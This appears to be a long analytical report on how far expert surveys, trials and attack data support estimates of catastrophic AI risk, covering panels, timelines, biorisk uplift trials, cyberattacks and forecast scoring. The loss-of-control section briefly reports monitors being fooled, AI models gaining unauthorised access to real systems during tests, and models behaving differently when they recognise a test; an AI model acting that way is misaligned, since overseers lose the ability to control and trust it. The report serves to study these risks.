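| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

Each estimate in the table comes from fewer than 272 people. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

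The fairly narrow intervals describe how much the average would vary if the team drew similar panels from the same pool of experts. They don't cover errors shared by the whole pool. If the illustrative correlation of 0.3 applied to the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities, the margin of error would be about seven times as wide.

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average. In all five cases it is larger than the average itself, probably because a minority of very high answers pulled the average up. For example, if 75 of 100 experts said 5% and the other 25 said 69%, the average would be 21%, even though three-quarters of the experts answered below 10%. The standard deviation would be 28 points, and both figures would be close to the real ones for weapons and cyberattacks. The number of panellists who gave more than 10% for each risk would be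 a better measure of agreement than the average, and anyone can count them in the team's published data.

The team defined consensus only for its questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The median also had to account for more than 60% of ratings according to the main text, or more than 50% according to the supplement. By this measure, the panel agreed well at the extremes. It reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and in 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The team thought such thresholds unsuitable for severity, where each expert had spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. That is reasonable, but it leaves the study's best-known finding without any measure of consensus. The team did write that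 experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

Experts can also give similar ratings while answering different questions. One panellist asked whether harm from AI meant all the harm it does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. For example, some formulas for estimating kidney function overrate the health of certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. But the panellist noted that the likely alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. Two experts could agree on how many patients would die with the formula and without it, yet give very different ratings because one counted all the harm and the other only the additional harm.

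All 272 panellists chose up to three risks that concerned them most, and their answers varied widely. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The two rankings came from different questions and different groups of people, since only specialists had rated severity.

The team warns in a footnote that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". It also warns readers not to combine the 18 risks into a probability of at least one catastrophe, since it did not ask about this and the outcomes are probably related. Public accounts of the results mostly left out the first warning. The university's announcement described the result as "at least a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophe unless something changes, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from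 Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, has a heading stating that 18 risks "carry" that probability. A reader could easily take this for a measured property of the risks.

### Do other panels agree?

For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues instead sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. This leaves less room for people to nominate themselves, but prominent experts can still decline, and those in the same field have often read the same work.

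In the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI harm event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The agreement between experts and superforecasters is stronger evidence than agreement among experts alone. Superforecasters in the XPT were far less worried than experts about extinction from AI, so shared pessimism about AI can't easily explain why both groups expect a major harm event. However, both groups answered the same question after reading much the same news, and 50 deaths are enough for an event to count, which is a low bar for a technology that may soon help to run power grids and weapons.

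The median expert puts the chance that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. Two experts could agree on both numbers and still differ by a factor of five about the risk if one expects slow progress and the other rapid. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale could happen.

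The LEAP and Delphi results are difficult to reconcile. Both LEAP groups gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if it happened by 2050, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a chance of roughly 16% by then. The Delphi panel's average for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone was higher, at 21.5% by late 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50 and its financial threshold was the same. Part of the explanation may be that the Delphi study counted harms that LEAP's question left out, such as the global collapse of democracy. Also, a few very high answers raise an average but barely move a median. The panels may therefore disagree less than they seem to, but quoting only one of them as the view of "AI experts" would be misleading.

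### Do sceptics know less about the risks?

If some experts understand a question better than others, their agreement should count for more. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured their familiarity with AI safety as well as their opinions. It found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

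Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. If so, the views of people who know the literature deserve extra weight. But selection could also explain why people who know the arguments are more worried. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, while those who find the first few arguments unconvincing tend to stop reading. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported Field's study. People usually apply to such a programme because they already think the problem is important.

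Other evidence counts somewhat against the knowledge reading. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the passages had any effect. This was a weak test, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. But in the Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' estimates hardly changed after eight weeks of debate.

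Field's most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning. So if someone argues that sceptics doubt the risks because they don't know the safety literature, a sceptic could reply that worried people are worried because they don't know how the systems work. To test the claim about sceptics, researchers could offer places on a long AI safety course by lottery and compare the opinions of those who won and lost.

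The survey also shows how much an average depends on who replies. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. A sample made up equally of safety researchers and academics would have averaged about 2.4, which could have been reported as experts disagreeing that the risks are overstated.

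People agree more easily with vague statements. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people overstate those risks. Someone can consistently hold both views, so the 77% is weak evidence of how large experts think the danger is.

### Timelines that are decades apart

Experts also disagree about how soon very capable AI will arrive, which matters because LEAP's estimates of catastrophe depend on the pace of progress. In LEAP's eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of its happening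 by 2039, or roughly 20% without the assumption.

Five months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All six thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term refers roughly to AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

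The definitions differ, but they don't explain the gap. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's threshold is higher in one important way, because AI has to beat the top experts. If both groups held the same view of AI progress, the AI Futures Project should probably have given the later date. LEAP's cost limit and the need to convince a majority of the panel could delay its date somewhat, though hardly by two decades.

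Timing explains part of the difference, since the LEAP panel answered in April and May. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts, held somewhat more confidently because of better evidence. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group calls the METR report the biggest reason it changed its mind.

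Many others changed their minds after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses new forecasts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the many people who remain sceptical. Revising a forecast after strong new evidence is sensible, but an observer who treats each revision as separate support for short timelines counts METR's estimate several times. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, many of the new forecasts are too early for the same reason.

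Long timelines can also rest on a shared mistake. LEAP asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The medians were close, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, all three medians were probably too low.

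### How could agreement count for more?

Organisers should start with a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone whose opinion they want to represent, and invite people from it at random. Authors at a large machine learning conference would make a good frame for one kind of expert, and Field drew mostly on such a list. A low response rate can undo much of the benefit of random invitation, so organisers could pay a random hundred non-respondents to answer a single question. If their answers resemble those of the people who replied, self-selection is less of a worry. The Delphi team could make a cheaper check by comparing the panellists it invited with those who volunteered.

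Comparing the Delphi panel's first answers with its final ones would show how much of the agreement was there from the start. Panels could also ask experts in the first round which sources influenced them most. Suppose eight of ten forecasters rely mainly on the METR report and put the chance of some event at 50%, while the other two rely on separate evidence and put it at 10%. The average across forecasters is 42%. If we count the report as one source and the other two forecasters' evidence as a second, the average is 30%. Neither figure is automatically right, since one source may be much better than the other, but a large gap between them shows that the result depends on a single report.

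Researchers can also measure dependence directly by having, say, 30 experts forecast 40 events that will be settled within a year, then calculating how closely each pair's errors match. If the average correlation were 0.1, the panel would be as informative as about 7.7 independent experts. At 0.5, that number would fall to 1.9. LEAP already asks many of the same people enough short-term questions to try this. The correlation might well be higher for forecasts of catastrophes, because experts have less first-hand evidence about them and so rely more on the same few arguments.

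## Do different kinds of evidence point to the same level of risk?

Evidence that doesn't depend on expert judgement, such as a laboratory trial or a count of attacks, might reveal a mistake that all the experts share, whereas polling more experts won't. If several kinds of evidence pointed to the same level of risk, the estimate would have convergent objectivity. Researchers have enough evidence to try comparing the different kinds for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

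### Four sources on biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked for the probability again under each of thirteen possible AI capabilities. If AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing problems with laboratory experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

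Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute then ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

Two trials with novices followed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. It randomly assigned half of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other half to use the internet alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight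 and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked through biology problems on a computer, with or without AI, for up to 13 hours.

| Source | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Forecasts with and without an assumed AI ability | Yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Virology test | An AI model and teams of virologists | The model matches the top team |
| Laboratory trial | Novices with and without AI in a laboratory | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it complete the core tasks |
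| Computer trial | Novices with and without AI answering questions | Accuracy rises from about 5% to over 17% |

Only the elicitation gives a level of risk. The test and the trials measure things that affect the risk, so they can support or undermine a step in the threat model, but they cannot confirm the 0.3% or the 1.5%.

Taken literally, the elicitation and the virology test together imply a risk of 1.5%. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a condition holds should say 1.5% once they learn that it does, unless they have also learned something else. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the Institute surveyed a new panel some months after o3 passed the test, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. This was despite the new question being slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks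 that did $1 trillion of damage.

Some of the new panel may not have heard about o3's result. Others may have decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed to before AI passed it, or may have been counting on safeguards. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their safeguards and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Whatever the reason, the 1.5% was an answer to a hypothetical question, and a later panel did not repeat it after the hypothetical had come true, so it should not be quoted as experts' present estimate.

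### Two trials, two answers

The best-known figure from the computer trial, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so an odds ratio exaggerates the change in accuracy unless correct answers are very rare. An increase in accuracy from about 5% to 17% makes correct answers about 3.4 times as common.

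For the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). If we assume 5% accuracy without AI, the computer trial's range on the same scale is about 2.4 to 5.3. The two ranges barely overlap, so the results do differ, but by less than a comparison of "four times as accurate" with "no significant difference" suggests.

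The laboratory trial also provides weaker evidence than it seems to about the whole sequence of core tasks. Only nine people completed the sequence, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because fewer succeeded than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, and with AI multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise the share of novices who succeed from 6.6% to about 17%.

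The group with AI did better on some of the finer measurements. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and 69% of its members managed this task, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The trials probably have conflicting results because they measure different abilities. Someone answering questions at a computer mostly needs information and reasoning, which the AI models of 2025 could provide. Someone working in a laboratory also needs steady hands and has to notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

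Novices also got less out of the AI than they could have. In the computer trial, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of what they were working on. But those who used the AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, so practice with AI may not fully solve this problem.

On one of the eight benchmarks in the computer trial, novices did no better with AI (0.53) than without it (0.58). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based. If so, AI helped novices on the other benchmarks largely by finding the right information. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark had other problems, including a missing part of the instructions.

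*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a comparison of the two trials, concludes that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. This seems right for the AI of mid-2025, and it is the one claim on which the evidence converges. But it concerns only one step in the threat model, and the AI models in both trials are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say that nobody should use their results as a worst-case estimate.

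### What forecasters expected in the laboratory

Before the laboratory results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. These are their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
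| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the order stayed the same in more than 75% of resampling checks.

The virologists look more accurate on how much AI would multiply the success rate. They expected an increase of a third, while the superforecasters expected a doubling. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks is an increase of 32%, though this estimate is very uncertain and the match may be luck. A risk model needs both the success rate and AI's effect on it, and a panel could be good at estimating the effect but bad at estimating the rate.

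Forecasters in these studies expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Raising or lowering every forecast of AI's abilities would not have fixed both mistakes. The forecasters misjudged the gap between how well AI does on a test and how useful it is in practice, and most AI risk estimates depend on that gap.

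Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and gave their estimates again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a sensible reaction to a trial that could easily have missed a real effect and tested models that were already being replaced. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median estimate was 0.7%.

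The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues describe as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so nobody can tell how much of the consensus came from the trial.

### Are the biological sources independent?

Righetti (2025) offers what looks like a second line of evidence for the same level of risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by individuals or very small groups using six parameters, including how many people could make a virus, how many of those would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. It draws on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey. If AI crossed two thresholds, the estimated annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject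 experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

These figures are close to the elicitation's 0.3% and 1.5%, but that is weak evidence of convergence. Righetti also co-wrote the elicitation, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, helped with the survey behind the model. Righetti's numbers may have influenced the reviewers, who gave their own while reviewing them. The estimates also describe different events, since the Institute's surveys count epidemics that start with a laboratory accident as well. Finally, the 90% range for the higher figure in Righetti's model is so wide, from 0.15% to 13%, that it would have included almost any forecast the experts were likely to make.

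The model is more useful as a guide to what to measure. One of its thresholds is met if a trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus. The laboratory trial used easier tasks and different people, but its range for the core tasks includes an increase of slightly more than ten percentage points, so it can't show that the AI of 2025 was below the threshold.

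Several people worked on more than one of these studies. Righetti is also a senior author of the laboratory trial, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-wrote both the elicitation and the computer trial. Shared authors weaken the independence of the evidence most where judgement shapes the result. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, the people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI, and the team registered its plan of analysis before it learned which group was which. Because of this procedural objectivity, Righetti's opinions could have influenced the choice of tasks but hardly the number of people who completed them.

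The four sources amount to about two independent ones, because three of them rely at least partly on the Virology Capabilities Test. If that test turned out to be a poor guide to practical skill, AI outscoring the virologists would mean little, and there would be no reason to raise the risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. The computer trial would lose one of its eight benchmarks, and perhaps others of the same type. The laboratory results would not be affected.

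Expert estimates often depend on test scores more than people realise. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data from evaluations or real incidents. If a panel raises its estimate after seeing an AI model's high benchmark score, a report that cites both the score and the estimate as reasons for concern counts the score twice. In SaferAI's cyber models, experts base their estimates on benchmark scores by design. The experts add knowledge about how criminals work, but their estimates are not evidence that the benchmark measures the right thing. AI models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which would distort both the scores and every estimate based on them.

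### Did the attacks of autumn 2026 confirm the cyber models?

In late 2025, SaferAI's models predicted more damage from AI-assisted attackers in most of their scenarios. A year later, there are some real attacks to compare with those predictions. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen these attacks increase across multiple sectors since September. Attackers had combined software meant for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones.

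The agency also said that AI made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and possible on a larger scale, but that the weaknesses were not new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In the toy ransomware model, this would mainly raise the number of attackers and how many attempts each makes, rather than the chance of completing a difficult step. SaferAI found that different factors drove the increase in different scenarios, so the British evidence fits some of its models better than others.

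Businesses told Japan's privacy regulator of 830 cases of unauthorised access in the first half of October, compared with 303 in the whole of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The table converts these figures into daily rates, treating 16 October as the end of the October period because the regulator's data stop there.

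| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate was about five times as high in October as in September, and the number of successful attacks in the toy model rises 5.4-fold with AI. The toy figures are invented, so the match is a coincidence and not evidence about the level of risk. It would look impressive in a report that did not say the figures were invented.

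Xinhua's account does not mention AI, but *Double Trouble* (2026), from the Japanese site Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. A month later, the same site published *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), whose title suggests another possible explanation. If 200 companies store customer records with one provider, a single break-in can produce 200 reports. A fivefold rise in reports could come from a much smaller rise in attacks, with or without AI. Companies may also have become quicker to report once the leaks were in the news.

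Three weeks before Britain's NCSC announced the marked rise, it warned that one was likely in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. This report and the later announcement can both be true. Criminals could be using AI to exploit old weaknesses that firms had never fixed, rather than newly discovered ones. Or gangs that would have attacked anyway may have switched to AI, so that AI-assisted attacks rose much faster than attacks in general. In that case, counting only AI-assisted attacks would overstate what AI had added.

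Jackson and colleagues expect this problem to get worse. Public databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will have fewer AI-free attacks to use as a baseline. Eventually, researchers may be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people and giving some of them AI.

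A model built in 2025, the NCSC's observations and probably the Japanese reports all suggest that AI leads to more successful cyberattacks. The model-builders could not have seen the attacks of 2026, so this agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two panels would be. It gives some support to the threat model but very little to the risk estimate, because the sources don't provide comparable figures for the size of the effect. SaferAI estimated damage in dollars for particular kinds of attack, the NCSC gave no total, and the Japanese regulator counts reports of all kinds of attack.

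### What could converge for loss of control?

No AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so there are no outcomes to count. Jackson and colleagues point out that there are also no historical analogues and no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, from which the cyber modellers took their list of steps.

One recent result shows how easily people could mistake agreement among language models for evidence about the level of risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked many language models a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered earlier. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

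The language models' estimates are much closer together than the humans', but the models were trained on heavily overlapping collections of text, in which people have often quoted figures near 10%. The models' estimates also showed no clear relation to their release dates. If the estimates reflected the evidence, they would probably have changed as the evidence changed, although new reasons for worry and for reassurance could have cancelled out. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might be because more capable models identify more dangers, or just because they have absorbed more of what worried people write.

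Different kinds of evidence could still agree on the earlier steps of a threat model. For an AI system to escape and do serious harm, it has to be capable of evading its developer's controls, it has to try, and the controls have to fail. Researchers can study each step in more than one way, and the strength of controls is the easiest example. A METR researcher fooled Anthropic's internal monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic did not notice at the time that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The first finding came from a deliberate attack and the second from old records, so it is hard to see how a single mistake could have produced both. Both are evidence for the limited claim that a company's monitoring can miss things, which is better supported than any figure for the chance of extinction.

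Whether systems would *try* to escape is harder to study, because a test that tempts a model to misbehave may not be a good guide to what it does without the temptation. Researchers could compare such tests with records of ordinary use and with measurements of what happens inside the model. If all three showed the same tendency, the evidence would converge. The last step, in which an escaped system causes a catastrophe that people can't stop, would still rest on argument alone. A risk estimate that multiplies all the steps together hides this difference, so modellers should show which steps have independent evidence.

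### Combining several risk models

If no single model of a risk deserves much confidence, analysts can build several and compare them. Climate scientists, weather forecasters and epidemiologists call such a collection an ensemble. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that AI risk needs several models, partly because different questions call for different ones. A regulator who asks whether a system has crossed a threshold needs a different model from one who asks which safeguard works best.

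An ensemble of models is only informative if the models differ in ways that matter. Jackson has also proposed a Bayesian network for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which is a diagram of factors that affect one another's probabilities. It includes the precautions that defenders take, while SaferAI's models assume that defenders do not react. If the two approaches gave similar results for the same threat, leaving out defenders' reactions would probably not matter much. If the results were far apart, analysts would first check whether those reactions explained the difference.

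Weather forecasters often combine their models by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and one gives an 80% chance of rain while the other gives 40%. If it rains, the first model's weight rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. If the first model then gives a 30% chance of rain for the next day and the second gives 60%, the combined forecast is 40%. After a few hundred days, the weights reflect a long record of predictions. AI catastrophes have no such record, so the weights would stay where the analysts first set them, and the average would look more scientific than it was.

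The same precaution can help most in models with very different damage totals. The next table compares three versions of the toy ransomware model. The original gives $10.8 million of damage a year. The second has ten times as many attackers. In the third, any gang that gains administrator rights steals the firm's data and threatens to publish it, which does $1 million of damage whether or not the gang also locks the files. The lower rows show how much three precautions would save each year.

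| | Original | More attackers | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | $10.8 million | $108 million | $27 million |
| Halve the chance of locking files | $5.4 million | $54 million | $0 |
| Cut the chance of getting in from 0.6 to 0.5 | $1.8 million | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| Cut the damage per attack by 10% | $1.1 million | $10.8 million | $2.7 million |

The original model and the version with more attackers give damage estimates that differ by a factor of ten, but they rank the precautions identically because the number of attackers multiplies every row equally. This helps modellers, since the number of attackers is one of the quantities experts disagree about most, but it also means the rankings were guaranteed to match. The version with data theft changes the steps of the attack, and the best precaution becomes the worst. Matching rankings from two models are therefore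 evidence for the ranking only if the models could have ranked the precautions differently.

A ranking also can't show whether a precaution is worth its price. If keeping gangs out of the network costs $5 million a year, that is well worth paying in the version with more attackers, but not in the other two.

### Which studies would add independent evidence?

For biological risk, the most valuable study would be another laboratory trial with current AI models and more people. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, each group would need at least 250 people for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Such a trial would be expensive, so researchers could also make partial progress their main measure, since many more people complete some of the steps than all of them. They should include people with some laboratory experience, who may be better at spotting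 an AI model's mistakes. *From Protocol to Pipette* suggests testing what happens when a novice plans the work with AI and trained staff or automated equipment carry it out. That would show whether the difficulty of laboratory work still reduces the risk when novices don't have to do that work themselves.

For cyberattacks, the easiest improvement is to count failed attacks as well as successful ones. If attempts and successful break-ins both rise fivefold, AI has made attacks more common, but if only the successes rise, it has made attacks more effective, and defenders need a different response. Researchers can count attempts with decoy computers set up to record attacks, which doesn't depend on victims reporting them. Regulators could also add two questions to their reporting forms, asking whether there were signs of AI use and whether the breach began at an outside supplier. The supplier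 question would let Japan's regulator count how many separate break-ins led to its 830 reports.

People who run expert elicitations can test how much their panels add to the benchmarks. They could randomly divide the experts into two groups, showing one the AI system's test scores and the other only records of real incidents. If both groups gave similar estimates, that would support the estimates better than agreement among experts who had all read the same scores. If the estimates differed, the gap would show how much of the usual estimate comes from the tests.

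Teams producing different kinds of evidence should also avoid learning one another's results too early. A modeller who knows that experts have put a risk at 1.5% may stop looking for errors when the model gives 1%, but keep looking when it gives 0.01%. Parry and colleagues collected their forecasts before anyone outside the trial knew its result, and modellers could likewise deposit their estimates before the results of an elicitation or trial come out.

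## Can the probabilities be tested against what happens?

If forecasters put their estimates on record before the result is known, anyone can score the estimates afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

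In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 XPT had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their scores are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Both are very poor, but a single poor score proves little, because even if forecasters are well calibrated, about one in 43 of the things they give a 2.3% chance should happen.

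A good average score requires more than calibration. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on six. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she gets a better score of 0.15 because she can distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely.

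The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of rain can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.30 by saying 0% or 60%.

### How did the XPT's forecasters do?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. These questions covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

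| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' figures have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time. The four mistakes are not independent, since anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, run by Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters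 also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

Both the experts and the superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better forecasts may owe as much to enthusiasm for their own field as to knowledge of it.

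Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the Olympiad question.

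The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. If three people give an event chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, their scores average 0.31 whether or not it happens, while their median scores 0.25 (lower is better). The median helps in this way only when people's errors point in opposite directions, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress.

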